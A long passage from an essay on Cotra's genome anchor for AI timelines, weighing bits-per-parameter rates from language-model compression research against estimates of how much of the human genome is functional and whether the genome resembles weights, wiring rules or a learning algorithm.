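Later bounds didn't need such extreme compression. Lotfi and colleagues had counted each document as one example, because the formula requires independent examples and neighbouring words aren't independent. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) counts tokens instead, which gives far more data points. The resulting guarantee is weaker because it covers new next tokens only in contexts that already occur in the training text.

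The 2025 paper by Finzi and colleagues tightened the token version. It measures loss in nats, a unit of about 1.44 bits:

Loss on new tokens ≤ training loss + C ln V + (Σ + √2) √C + rounding loss

C is essentially the length of the description, in nats, divided by the number of training tokens. V is the vocabulary size, and Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. In a typical case from the paper, a network has 20 training tokens per parameter and is stored at 3 bits per parameter, which makes C about 1/9. The training loss is about 2 nats and the guarantee adds 1.8, giving a bound of about 3.8 nats. This is far from vacuous, since random guessing would give a loss of 11 nats.

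The earlier bound required compressing models to a few thousandths of a bit per parameter, while the later one works at 3 or 4 bits, because the mathematics and the definition of an example changed. The low rate reflects what the earlier bound required and doesn't measure how much information an ordinary language model contains.

### How learned information grows with size

The 2025 paper also estimates how much networks learn, using an older idea called prequential coding. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the next piece of text with the network's current predictions, both of them train on that piece, and they repeat this until the text runs out. The receiver then has the text and the trained network. Subtracting the bits that the finished network would need to encode the same text leaves an estimate for the network alone:

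Learned bits ≈ sum over training tokens of (loss when the token arrived − loss under the final network)

The information a network learns is the area between its loss curve during training and the curve's final level. If the part of the loss that depends on data falls as B × D^(−β), where D is the number of tokens, this area is β/(1 − β) × B × D^(1−β). With β at 0.37, learned information grows as D^0.63. Compute-optimal training, which gets the lowest loss from a fixed amount of computation, uses about 20 tokens per parameter at every size, so a network with ten times the parameters learns about 4.3 times as much.

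Finzi and colleagues measured this area for the Pythia models, a family of open language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and fitted it with 6e5 × N^(0.5 ± 0.1) bits. With the fitted exponent of 0.5, a network with ten times the parameters learns only 3.2 times as many bits, so learned bits per parameter fall as networks grow.

The rate depends on the size of the network, so these bounds don't mean that the genome should convert at a very low rate. We have to find the size at which the network has learned as much as the genome holds. Setting 6e5 × √P equal to 6e9 gives P = 1e8, which is 0.88 orders of magnitude below Cotra's count. At that size the fit implies 60 bits per parameter, which is more than even a 32-bit parameter can hold, so the estimate must be far too high there. A 4-bit copy gives a much better upper limit.

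The fitted curve drops below 4 bits per parameter only at around 20 billion parameters. It drops below 1 bit at 360 billion parameters, where the network would have learned 360 billion bits, or 60 genomes' worth. By this measure, only networks that hold much more information than a genome store less than one bit per parameter.

### Epiplexity and a shorter code

A later paper by some of the same researchers, *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), defines what such an estimate should measure. Of all the programs that can predict a dataset within a fixed budget of computation, the best is the one that minimizes its own length plus the length of the data when encoded with its predictions. That program's length is the data's epiplexity, the structure that a learner with this budget can extract. The rest of the information is random to that learner. In a dataset of small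 images, more than 99% of the information was random in this sense.

The definition depends on the compute budget because computation can replace description. The researchers trained networks to predict a cellular automaton, a row of cells that repeatedly change according to a simple rule. Networks with little computation learned a growing collection of patterns and how they collide. Above a certain budget, a network that could work through the steps one at a time did better, and the estimated length of its description dropped abruptly, probably because it had learned the rule itself. If growing a brain from a genome also replaces description with computation, an ordinary network might need more than 6e9 bits to do the same job, which would raise the parameter count by an amount nobody can yet estimate.

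The epiplexity paper also explains why the prequential estimate isn't rigorous. The estimate subtracts one upper bound from another, and the difference between two upper bounds need not be an upper bound on anything. It also doesn't show that anyone could rebuild the network in a reasonable time.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a code without these faults. A teacher network trains on real text. At each step, a student network uses reproducible random numbers to generate a numbered series of candidate batches of text from its own predictions. A selection rule picks one candidate so that the chosen batch looks like a random sample from the teacher, and the student trains on it. The code records only the number of the chosen candidate. Anyone with the initial student and the list of numbers can replay the training without the teacher or the real text.

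Encoding each choice takes about as many bits as the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much the student's and teacher's predictions differ, so it takes almost no bits where the two agree. The length of the code is the sum of these divergences over training, and researchers can compute it without writing the code out. Writing it out would usually be impractical, because the number of candidates to search grows exponentially with the number of bits each choice takes.

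Qiu and colleagues report a code of about 1 bit per parameter for compute-optimal language models. This is well below the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues found such networks can store, so a network trained on ordinary text seems to use only part of its capacity. The number of bits per parameter also falls as a power law in network size.

One of the paper's results implies a lower rate. For a 247-million-parameter network that reads text one character at a time, from a set of 96 characters, the token bound adds 0.26 nats to the training loss. Putting this into the formula, with Σ from 0 to 0.5, gives 0.3 to 0.5 bits per parameter. At 0.4 bits, the genome converts to 1.5e10 parameters.

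That network's description is only about 1e8 bits, a sixtieth of the genome's 6e9, so the number of bits per parameter should be lower still at the genome's size. Suppose that the largest model Qiu and colleagues trained on web text, which has a billion parameters, takes exactly 1 bit per parameter to describe. The genome has six times as many bits as that model's description. If learned information grows as N^0.63, where N is the number of parameters, it takes 1.7e10 parameters to reach 6e9 bits. If it grows as N^0.5, it takes 3.6e10. Both exponents come from the prequential estimates and may not hold for this code.

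| Basis | Bits per parameter | P, whole genome | Orders of magnitude from 7.5e8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prequential fit, Pythia models | 60 | 1e8 | −0.88 |
| Requential code, reported rate | 1 | 6e9 | +0.90 |
| Requential code, text by character | 0.4 | 1.5e10 | +1.30 |
| Requential code, extrapolated with N^0.63 | 0.35 | 1.7e10 | +1.36 |
| Requential code, extrapolated with N^0.5 | 0.17 | 3.6e10 | +1.68 |
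| SubLoRA, estimated | 0.002 | 3e12 | +3.60 |

### Whether such a rate can be used

SubLoRA's rate fails because the network barely works. The requential code is also lossy, because it describes the student exactly but the student only approximates the teacher. However, at 1 bit per parameter and 20 tokens per parameter, the student and teacher differ by an average of only about 0.05 bits per token, whereas SubLoRA lost 6 bits per token. Training also adjusts all the student's weights, so they all belong in P.

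A more serious complaint is that the code doesn't contain the weights. Recovering them means rerunning the training, which takes about as much computation as ordinary training. No one could run the network directly from the code, so it seems odd to call the code's length the size of the network. But a genome doesn't contain a brain in that sense either. An organism has to develop, in a cell that already works, before the sequence affects behaviour. If anything, a code that needs a long process to produce the weights is closer to a genome than a file of weights is.

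The rate is also only an upper limit, because the code includes bits for things the student learned early and later forgot. Qiu and colleagues expect that better-chosen teachers would shorten the code substantially. A shorter code would lower the rate and raise the parameter count.

The main limit on using these rates is that the number of learned bits doesn't determine the number of parameters. Qiu and colleagues compared networks of different sizes at the same loss and found that the larger ones had shorter codes, over a range of about a hundredfold in parameter count. An ensemble of networks also had a shorter code than a single network. A network with the 3e14 parameters of Cotra's neural network anchor could in principle have a code of 6e9 bits, or 0.00002 bits per parameter, and the genome anchor would then give the same parameter count as the neural network anchor.

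A bits-per-parameter rate is therefore meaningful only for a stated amount of training. Cotra's formula ties the number of examples to the number of parameters, and compute-optimal training is the closest case that researchers have measured. If the genome's bits are meant to match what a network has learned, this supports rates of about 0.2 to 1 bit per parameter and parameter counts from 6e9 to roughly 4e10. Storage capacity is still the better rate for matching the size of the space that evolution searched.

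Rates of 0.01 bits per parameter and below would require either a network as damaged as SubLoRA's or one trained on very little data for its size. A rate of 0.1 is harder to dismiss because, if the N^0.5 extrapolation is right, a compute-optimal network reaches it at 1e11 parameters. That network would have learned 1e10 bits, less than twice the number in the genome.

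## How much of the genome describes a brain

The conversions so far divide 6e9 bits by some number of bits per parameter, which assumes a network would have to match every base in the human genome. Most of those bases probably do nothing. Leaving them out changes the parameter count more than switching between storage capacities for well-trained networks does.

### Counting the bases

The complete human reference sequence has 3,117,292,070 bases, according to *Effective Genome Size*, a documentation page for the genome-analysis software deepTools. At two bits per base, that is 6.23e9 bits, or 779 megabytes. Using this figure instead of 750 megabytes would raise Cotra's parameter count by 4%, or 0.02 orders of magnitude.

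Pritchard (2023), in *A genome owner’s starter pack*, counts both parents' copies of the genome and gets about 1.5 gigabytes. The second copy adds very little information, since the two differ at only about one base in a thousand. Recording which bases differ takes about 0.011 bits per base, by the same entropy formula used for positions in a pruned network, and recording the new letters takes another 0.002. The total for the whole genome is about 4e7 bits, or 5 megabytes.

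A single copy doesn't compress much either. Programs designed for DNA typically compress human sequence to about 1.6 bits per base, which makes the genome 5e9 bits and lowers Cotra's count to 6.2e8 (−0.08 orders of magnitude). Half to two-thirds of the genome consists of inactivated transposable elements, stretches of DNA that once copied themselves from place to place, but most of the copies are old and have mutated separately, so they no longer match exactly. The deepTools page lists about 2.73 billion unique stretches of 50 bases in the complete sequence, 87% of the number there would be if none were repeated.

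DNA scrambled by a hundred million years of mutation takes at least as many bits to store as a working gene of the same length, because random letters don't compress.

The raw size of a genome is also a poor guide to what an animal can do. The mouse reference genome has 2.65 billion bases, 85% of the human number, so Cotra's version of the anchor gives nearly as many parameters for a mouse as for a human. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, but its genome of 100 million bases is smaller than that of thale cress, a plant with no neurons and 119 million bases. The lungfish genome is 60 times larger than ours, which at one parameter per byte would imply a network of 4.5e10 parameters.

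### The share that selection protects

Evolutionary biologists call a base functional if natural selection tends to remove changes to it. Sequence protected in this way is called constrained, and researchers find it by comparing species.

*8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* (Rands, Meader and colleagues, 2014) uses insertions and deletions to estimate how much of the genome is protected by selection. In DNA that does nothing, these changes accumulate at random, and the distances between neighbouring ones follow a predictable distribution. Pairs of mammal genomes had far more long stretches without insertions or deletions than this distribution predicts, and the estimate is based on that excess.

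Estimates of how much of the human genome is constrained depend on which species it is compared with. Humans and horses share about 110 million constrained bases, but humans and mice share only 69 million, or 2.2% of the genome. Protein-coding sequence is very stable, but species gain or lose half of their other constrained sequence in roughly 130 million years, so a comparison between distant relatives misses whatever has changed since they split. Rands and colleagues therefore extrapolated to zero evolutionary distance and estimated that 8.2% of the human genome is constrained, with a range of 7.1 to 9.2%, or 220 to 286 million bases. The extrapolation depends on the total amount of functional sequence staying constant over time, which they admit they can't formally justify.

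The Zoonomia project aligned the genomes of 240 mammals. *Evolutionary constraint and innovation across hundreds of placental mammals* (Christmas, Kaplow et al., 2023) reports that at least 332 million human bases have changed less than neutral repeats would. Its abstract gives this as about 10.7% of the genome, while *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens* (Ponting, 2023) gives 11.6% for the same number of bases. The percentages apparently differ because Ponting divides by 2.85 billion bases instead of 3.1 billion.

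Ponting points out that the project's method ignored known variation in the mutation rate along chromosomes. The team applied the method to four other mammals and found between 239 and 367 million constrained bases, but concluded that it couldn't show whether the amount really differs between mammals. So far, the amount of functional sequence doesn't separate humans from other mammals any better than raw genome size does.

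Comparisons across all mammals can also miss DNA that became functional recently. *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes* describes regulatory elements (DNA that controls when genes are active) that are constrained in primates but not in other mammals, and reports signs that selection still preserves them in living people.

### The ENCODE figure of 80%

The Encyclopedia of DNA Elements (ENCODE) project mapped biochemical activity by recording where cells copy DNA into RNA, where regulatory proteins attach to the DNA, and how cells package it. About 80% of the genome showed at least one kind of activity, and ENCODE called all of that 80% functional.

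Rands and colleagues object that this share depends on researchers' choice of experiments and statistical cutoffs. Activity is also weak evidence of usefulness. The Zoonomia team checked 15.6 million places where regulatory proteins attach and found that 88% weren't conserved. In *We simply cannot go on being so vague about ‘function’*, Doolittle (2018) discusses a survey of 31 human tissues that found more than 30 million kinds of RNA with no apparent function.

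*The extent of functionality in the human genome* argues that a lack of conservation doesn't show a lack of function. Conservation is measured against a baseline, usually old transposable elements, which are assumed to have no function. If many of these elements were useful, and so changed slowly, other sequences would look less conserved than they are.

The objection applies to Rands and colleagues, who used such a baseline. However, they got similar distances between species from sites in genes where changing a letter doesn't change the protein. Nearly all the old elements also had the pattern of insertions and deletions expected of DNA that does nothing. The baseline therefore seems sound enough for an estimate near 10%.

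*A Statistical Framework to Predict Functional Non-Coding Regions in the Human Genome* combined 22 measures of conservation and biochemical activity and reached an intermediate figure, predicting that 33.3% of the genome is functional. The method assumes that the measures are independent once we know whether a base is functional. This is doubtful because biochemical signals tend to occur together, and counting them as separate evidence could make DNA that is merely active look functional.

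The genome anchor needs a narrower measure than ENCODE's. In the conference abstract *The evolution of imperfection and imperfection of evolution*, Graur (2016) distinguishes "literal" DNA, where selection acts on the order of the letters, from "indifferent" DNA, where selection acts only on whether the sequence is present. A spacer that keeps two genes apart may be useful to the organism, but it carries almost no information if any letters would do.

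These are the parameter counts for each estimate, at Cotra's 8 bits per parameter and at the 3.6 bits that Morris and colleagues measured with random strings:

| Basis | Share of genome | P at 8 bits | Orders from 7.5e8 | P at 3.6 bits | Orders from 7.5e8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rands and colleagues | 8.2% | 6.2e7 | −1.09 | 1.4e8 | −0.74 |
| Round figure | 10% | 7.5e7 | −1.00 | 1.7e8 | −0.65 |
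| Christmas and colleagues | 10.7% | 8.0e7 | −0.97 | 1.8e8 | −0.62 |
| Combined measures | 33.3% | 2.5e8 | −0.48 | 5.6e8 | −0.13 |
| ENCODE | 80% | 6.0e8 | −0.10 | 1.3e9 | +0.25 |

If only a tenth of the genome, or 6e8 bits, describes the brain, Cotra's figure of 7.5e8 parameters would be correct if each parameter took 0.8 bits. Few measured storage capacities are that low. Qiu and colleagues' code for compute-optimal networks comes close, at about 1 bit per parameter, but that rate rises as networks get smaller. If a network with 1e9 parameters takes 1e9 bits to describe, and description length grows with size as the earlier extrapolations assumed, then 6e8 bits correspond to 3.6e8 to 4.4e8 parameters, which is still 0.2 to 0.3 orders of magnitude below Cotra's figure.

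A constrained base also probably holds less than two bits. In a gene, three bases have 64 possible combinations but only 21 meanings (20 amino acids and a stop signal), so they specify at most log2(21) = 4.4 bits, or about 1.5 bits per base. Sites where regulatory proteins attach can often vary in both sequence and location. At 1.5 bits per constrained base, every count based on constraint falls by another 0.12 orders of magnitude.

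### The brain's share

A neural network has no liver or immune system, so f should arguably cover only the part of the genome that shapes the brain, but nobody knows how large that part is.

Counting the genes expressed in the brain, meaning those that brain cells copy into RNA, overstates the brain's share of the genome. Surveys find that the brain expresses around four-fifths of all protein-coding genes, so counting only those would lower f by just 0.1 orders. Many of these genes are active in nearly every cell, where they extract energy from sugar, repair DNA and build proteins. A neuron would die without them, but they don't determine what it connects to or how it learns. They are like a computer's chip and power supply, which aren't counted as parameters. Some of the RNA is also noise, as in the tissue survey that Doolittle discusses.

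Counting genes also leaves out most of the relevant sequence. Of the 101 million constrained bases that Zoonomia could identify individually, 80% lie outside the protein-coding parts of genes. According to Pritchard, a neuron differs from a liver cell mainly in how much of each protein it makes. The DNA that controls these amounts works differently in different cells, and a sequence that matters in the liver may have no effect in a neuron. Much of what distinguishes a brain from other organs is therefore probably in regulatory sequence.

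Counting only genes that are much more active in the brain than elsewhere would instead give too low a count. An embryo uses many of the same genes to lay out its brain, limbs and gut, and some genes are active for only a few days.

The parameter count falls by another 0.3 orders of magnitude if half of the functional sequence concerns the brain, and by one order if a tenth does. With a functional fraction of 10% and 3.6 bits per parameter, the count is 8.3e7 in the first case and 1.7e7 in the second. The evidence doesn't favour either share, but the adjustment can only lower the count.

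### How much sequence selection can maintain

We can also estimate f from how much information selection could protect. Each generation copies the genome with errors, and selection has to remove the harmful ones as fast as they arise.

Suppose 100 adults have 200 children, and 100 of the children die before they can reproduce. If each death removes one harmful mutation, the population can tolerate at most 100 new ones per generation, or half a mutation per child. With an error rate of one in 1,000 per base, the genome can have at most 500 bases in which mutations do harm. In a longer functional sequence, harmful mutations would build up faster than deaths could remove them.

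In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applied this reasoning to mammals. He assumed that selection adds about one bit per generation, because half the offspring fail to reproduce, and that the error rate is one in 100 million. He concluded that selection could maintain about 100 million meaningful bases, which is 2e8 bits or 25 megabytes. *The Case for Junk DNA* does a similar calculation for people, who each get 70 to 150 new mutations. If selection can remove only one harmful mutation per person per generation, about 1% of the genome can matter. More recent models suggest that people can sustain up to ten, which raises the limit to about 10%.

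Yudkowsky wrote a simulation to check his calculation, but its output didn't match his result. Wei Dai rewrote the program and found that the amount of information a population can maintain scales as the inverse square of the mutation rate, so halving the rate quadruples the amount. Yudkowsky then added a note advising readers not to cite his calculation. LessWrong's summary of the discussion explains that the mistake was to assume each death removes only one mutation. Individuals that die tend to have more harmful mutations than average, so each death can remove many.

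In a genome of 100,000 bases with the same error rate of one in 1,000, each child gets 100 new mutations. If the average individual already carries 10,000 harmful ones and mating shuffles them at random, the number varies between individuals by about 100, the square root of 10,000. Removing the worse half of the population then lowers the average by roughly 100, enough to cancel the new mutations. The population can therefore maintain a genome 200 times longer than the one-death rule allowed, although a tenth of its bases are wrong at any time.

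At the real error rate, the same calculation allows about 1e15 bases, hundreds of thousands of times as many as the human genome has. It unrealistically assumes that selection always removes exactly the worst half, but even much less efficient selection could exceed the 25-megabyte limit.

In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that the limit is testable because it implies that no organism has more than 25 megabytes of functional DNA. Humans now look like a counterexample. The 332 million constrained bases found by Zoonomia come to 83 megabytes at two bits each, and even the low end of the range from Rands and colleagues comes to 55 megabytes. The 101 million bases that Zoonomia could identify individually come to 25 megabytes, but this match is a coincidence, because that count depends on how many bases could be identified from the available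 genomes.

Graur (2017), in *An Upper Limit on the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*, made a related argument from fertility. Harmful mutations lower the average number of surviving offspring, so people must have more children to keep the population steady, but they can only have so many. Kever, in *New Limits to Functional Portion of Human Genome Reported*, reports Graur's conclusion that at most 25% of the genome is functional, with 10 to 15% more likely.

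Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens (2020), in *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*, reject the comparison behind this ceiling, between the average person and somebody with no harmful mutations, because nobody like that will ever exist. If 10% of the genome is functional, such a person would have 24 times the average fitness, which seems to require impossible numbers of children. The fittest person likely to occur among a billion would have only 1.9 times the average, if each harmful mutation lowers fitness by 1% when inherited from both parents. Even if the whole genome were functional, the figure would be 7.4. They conclude that this kind of argument probably can't rule out a large functional fraction, and they make no claim about the actual one. The evidence for about 10% therefore has to come from comparisons between species.

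### Information spread over many weakly selected bases

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, measure information by how far selection shifts the probabilities of outcomes from those that mutation and chance alone would produce. If selection fixes one of four equally likely letters at a site, the site holds two bits. If a site has two equally likely letters and selection raises the probability of the better one from one-half to about two-thirds, the site holds only about 0.09 bits.

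Small amounts of information at individual sites add up. In one simulation, 1,000 sites controlled a single trait, and selection barely affected any one of them. Each site held only 0.088 bits on average, but together they held 88 bits and kept the trait far from the value expected by chance.

Weak selection also maintains information much more cheaply. Hledík and colleagues measure its cost by how much fitness varies within the population, and compare the number of bits that selection can maintain per unit of cost:

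Strong selection: ln 2 / μ

Weak selection: up to N / (μ × (1 + 4Nμ))

Here μ is the mutation rate per site and N is the population size. With μ = 1e-8 and N = 10,000, strong selection maintains about 7e7 bits per unit of cost, and weak selection up to 1e12. At a cost of 0.03, which they call meagre in another calculation, weak selection could maintain 3e10 bits, five times as many as the genome can store. In a very large population, the weak-selection formula approaches 1/(4μ²), which matches the inverse-square dependence on mutation rate that Wei Dai found.

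Hledík and colleagues cite a result by the computer scientist Chris Watkins that without recombination, the shuffling of the parents' DNA in sexual reproduction, organisms can't maintain more than about ln(N)/μ bits, however strong selection is.

| Limit | Bits | P at 8 bits | Orders from 7.5e8 | P at 3.6 bits | Orders from 7.5e8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong selection, one unit of cost | 6.9e7 | 8.7e6 | −1.94 | 1.9e7 | −1.59 |
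| Yudkowsky's calculation | 2e8 | 2.5e7 | −1.48 | 5.6e7 | −1.13 |
| No recombination, N = 10,000 | 9e8 | 1.1e8 | −0.82 | 2.5e8 | −0.48 |
| Weak selection, capped by genome size | 6e9 | 7.5e8 | 0 | 1.7e9 | +0.35 |

The first three limits would lower Cotra's count, but none of them holds for a species that reproduces sexually and has many weakly selected sites. The last limit doesn't restrict the count. Hledík and colleagues warn against treating this limit as an estimate, because some selection is strong, nearby sites interfere with one another, and the true maximum for a given cost of selection is still unknown.

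Their results could still raise f. Comparisons between species are bad at detecting very weak selection, so the 90% of the genome that looks unconstrained could hold considerable information in total. If it averaged 0.2 bits per base, it would add about 5.4e8 bits to the 6e8 in the constrained tenth, nearly doubling the total. Nobody has measured that average, and it could be close to zero.

### The cell and the womb

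A genome works only with the right cell machinery and the right chemical signals during development, so even with a complete set of dinosaur DNA, we probably couldn't grow a dinosaur in an ostrich egg. On this view, the genome is only part of the description of a brain, and counting its bits gives too few parameters.

The womb could supply a great deal of the information that all human brains have in common. One reply is that the information must be mainly in the genome, because the same kind of womb can produce every human brain, however much people's genes differ. But this shows only that the genome carries most of the inherited differences between people.

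It's hard to see how a womb could specify the brain's wiring, because it has no known way to tell one region of a growing brain to connect to another. Some babies born ten to fifteen weeks early develop normally, so at least the last part of pregnancy doesn't seem to supply anything essential. The cell is a stronger candidate for a source of information outside the genome, since every organism starts from a working cell. However, the genome encodes the proteins in that cell, so only their starting arrangement would add new information.

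The egg and womb would have to supply 5.4e9 bits about the brain to bring the count from 7.5e7 back to 7.5e8 parameters at 8 bits each. That seems very unlikely, since it is nine times as many bits as the functional part of the genome holds. A trained network also depends on a computer and software that its parameters don't describe. The anchor already leaves these out, and they correspond to at least some of what the cell provides.

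## Whether the genome corresponds to weights, wiring rules or a learning algorithm

Dividing the genome's size in bits by the number of bits per parameter makes sense only if the genome plays the same role in a brain as weights do in a neural network. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, disputed that comparison when Cotra asked for comments in *Draft report on AI timelines*, the forum post that presented her report.

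Byrnes thinks most of the information in an adult brain comes from experience. He could see the point of the anchor if people learned nothing during their lives, because everything an adult brain does would then have to come from the genome. He compares the genome to the program that trains a network, which includes the architecture, the training method and the hyperparameters (settings that researchers choose before training, such as the learning rate). He compares synapses to the trained weights. He suspects that the truth lies between this analogy and Cotra's, but much closer to his own.

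### Two analogies and the number of lives

| In biology | Byrnes's analogy | Cotra's analogy, as Byrnes understands it |
|---|---|---|
| One life of a billion subjective seconds | One complete training of a model | One run within training, like one play of a video game |
| The genome | Hyperparameters | Trained parameters |
| An adult's synapses | Trained parameters | Perhaps the changing state of a running network |
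| Many lives | Several trainings with different hyperparameters | One complete training |

The analogies differ enormously in how many lives a project would have to simulate. Byrnes guesses 10 to 100, but admits he has no particular basis for this. He suggests looking at how often researchers retrain a model to adjust its hyperparameters, which they hardly ever do with the most expensive models. OpenAI trained the largest version of GPT-3 once, after working out the settings on smaller models. With K around 150, Cotra's formula gives about 2 billion examples, each lasting around five subjective years.

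Another commenter replied that Byrnes's analogy would make timelines much shorter. Transformative AI would take 1e29 to 1e30 FLOP, one or two orders of magnitude more than Cotra's lifetime anchor, compared with 3e33 for the genome anchor. Judging by eye from Cotra's charts, the commenter put the chance of transformative AI at about 50% by 2035, with her other assumptions unchanged. That date no longer looks early, as Astral Codex Ten describes current opinion as ranging from the late 2020s to the 2040s. But this isn't much evidence for Byrnes's analogy, because faster algorithmic progress explains most of the change in opinion.

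If Byrnes is right, the conversion rate doesn't matter, because the compute required depends on the number of training runs and the size of the trained network. Neither is found by dividing the genome's 6e9 bits by a conversion rate.

Whether 100 trainings could be enough depends on how much researchers already know. If each training only revealed success or failure, 100 of them would provide at most 100 bits of guidance. Byrnes points out that researchers can learn far more by examining a failed run and testing ideas on small models. Evolution could do neither. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, notes that the genome anchor implicitly assumes a training process structured like evolution.

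The length of the genome is a problem for Byrnes. Selection seems to protect a tenth of it, about 6e8 bits, while an ordinary training program probably takes less than a million. If those bits mostly describe a learning algorithm, it is hundreds of times longer than the ones researchers use, and they seem unlikely to find it in 100 attempts. If most of the bits describe how to build livers or wire up reflexes, the learning algorithm could be short enough for researchers to discover, and his guess looks more reasonable.

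A third commenter noted that adding the lifetime anchor (1e28) to the genome anchor (3e33) gives roughly the genome anchor. This doesn't address Byrnes's argument, because the sum still includes the compute for searching over genomes, which he thinks researchers can mostly avoid.

### A network that learns while it runs

The anchor can allow for lifetime learning if its 7.5e8 parameters describe a system that learns while it runs. Training would set the parameters, and anything the system learned afterwards would be stored in its state, the numbers that change as it runs. The genome would correspond to the fixed parameters and the synapses to the state, so the parameters wouldn't have to hold anything an adult has learned. Each of the anchor's examples lasts for subjective years, which leaves plenty of time for this learning.

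Byrnes considered this version too. He doubted that anyone could design a recurrent network of the usual type with far more information in its state than in its weights, and he is right about this type of network. It feeds its neurons' outputs back in at the next step, so its state has one number per neuron, but it can have a weight for every pair of neurons. A fully connected network with 7.5e8 weights has about 27,000 neurons, so its state has about 27,000 numbers, while a brain has at least 1e14 synapses.

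Transformers don't have this limit, because they store numbers for every token they have read. One of the GPT-2 models has 774 million parameters, almost the same as Cotra's count, in 36 layers with a width of 1,280. It stores two lists of 1,280 numbers per layer for each token:

2 × 36 × 1,280 = 92,160 numbers per token

After about 8,400 tokens, the state would contain more numbers than the network has parameters. If the network read 3.3 tokens a second for a billion seconds, the state would grow to 3e14 numbers, as many as there are parameters in Cotra's neural network anchor. By then, comparing each new token with all the stored ones would take about 2e15 FLOP per subjective second, within a factor of five of her 1e16. The genome anchor's unusual ratio of computation to parameters could therefore be normal for a network with few weights and a very large state.

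GPT-2 can read only 1,024 tokens at a time, and even a model with a long memory might not be able to learn a profession from it. The state can't hold more information than the text that produced it. At 15.6 bits per token, a lifetime of text comes to at most 5e10 bits, or eight to nine times the size of the genome. On that measure, Byrnes may well be right that experience supplies most of an adult's information, but the weights could still be as small as the genome.

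A brain stores much of what it learns by changing its synapses, and one rule can govern how any number of them change. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) proposes using relatively simple rules to adapt a large network, and describes earlier work in which similar connections share a rule. With such a design, 7.5e8 parameters could in principle control how 3e14 connections change.

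This is very close to calling the genome a learning algorithm. The remaining disagreement is about whether training has to find the rules from scratch, over billions of simulated years, or researchers can supply most of them.

### Concepts that the genome can't locate

Another argument is that the genome can't directly specify how a person responds to learned concepts. A child's concept of death forms among connections shaped by experience, and its location isn't predictable, so the genome can't include a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes them frightening. Researchers face the same problem when they try to find a concept inside a trained network.

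The genome can connect circuits to the senses because nerve fibres from the eye end in predictable places. A crude face detector in one of those places could trigger a reward. Many innate behaviours seem to need only a simple circuit like this. Two examples from *Complex computation from developmental priors* are mice reacting to looming shapes and newly hatched turtles heading for the sea.

People born blind develop very different functional areas, so a circuit that relied on the concept of a person being at a fixed position would fail in them. This counts against the objection that concepts may always form in roughly the same place. A better objection is that a crude innate detector could respond to the right things early in life, and the brain could then replace it with a learned one, as seems to happen when a chick imprints on its mother.

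If the argument is right, the genome's bits mainly specify senses, rewards, wiring and learning rules instead of knowledge. That fits Byrnes's later view of the brain, which Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes as a learning subsystem that starts out largely untrained and a separate steering subsystem. The essay also suggests that evolution built many specific cost functions, each of which might train a different part of the cortex. These functions could take up a lot of the genome, so a learning algorithm encoded there need not be short.

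### Generating a large network from a small one

Wiring rules lie between the two analogies. A rule isn't a weight, but it can produce weights, and researchers have measured how many.

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* that the human genome must contain rules for wiring neurons together, because it is too small to list their connections. A table of all possible connections among the 302 neurons of *C. elegans* takes about 90,000 bits, which fits easily into the worm's genome of 2e8 bits. The human cortex has about 1e10 neurons, and listing its connections would take at least 1e15 bits, which they estimate is five to six orders of magnitude more than the genome can hold. The "genomic bottleneck" is the limited space the genome has for wiring rules.

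They imitated this with two networks. The large one does the task, and a small generator supplies its weights. Each neuron in the large network has a binary label, 10 digits long in the simplest experiment. The generator takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair produces all of the large network's weights.

They trained the large network briefly on its task, trained the generator to reproduce the resulting weights, and then replaced the large network's weights with the generator's imperfect copy. Repeating this 500 times pushed the large network towards weights that both worked well and were easy for the generator to reproduce.

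These results are from two image tasks with ten categories each, where random guessing scores 10%. The 91% figure comes from a chart in the published version by Shuvaev and colleagues.

| Task | Weights in the large network | Parameters in the generator | Compression | Accuracy before further training | Accuracy of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,973 | 322× | 94% | 98% |
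| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,353 | 470× | 91% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 613 | 1,038× | 79% | 98% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1,369,738 | 14,958 | 92× | 76% | 89% |

Other tests used networks that learn from rewards. For the video game BeamRider, a network of 3.3 million parameters kept almost all of its score when compressed 492-fold, and still played very well at about 3,500-fold. Space Invaders gave similar results. For HalfCheetah, in which a simulated animal learns to run, the network had only 6,092 parameters. At 4.9-fold compression, it ran nearly as well on its first attempt as a fully trained network, and it ran somewhat less well at higher compression.

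Compression also changed how the cheetah ran. Ordinary training often produced tricks that earned the reward, such as tumbling or sliding along on its back, but the compressed networks learned only conventional running. With gravity 50% higher, all the networks did badly at first, but the compressed ones adapted much faster because they had no tricks to unlearn.

### What carried over to new tasks

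If a short code captures general wiring rules, networks made from it should help with related tasks. But in the simplest test, a network generated to classify digits learned to classify clothing slightly more slowly than a network with random weights.

Transfer worked better with photographs. Shuvaev and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 generator to set the initial weights of a network that then learned to read house numbers. The network learned as fast as one that started with a direct copy of all the trained weights, although the generator had 92 times fewer parameters. When they transferred only the first layer, the generated version reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for the direct copy. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights, presumably because those layers had specialised in the original photographs.

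On the original task, the generated networks started ahead of ordinary networks but didn't learn faster, improving along the same curve with further training. So the experiments show that a short code can supply innate ability, but they don't test whether it can supply a better learning algorithm. The researchers suggest future work that optimizes learning rules together with wiring.

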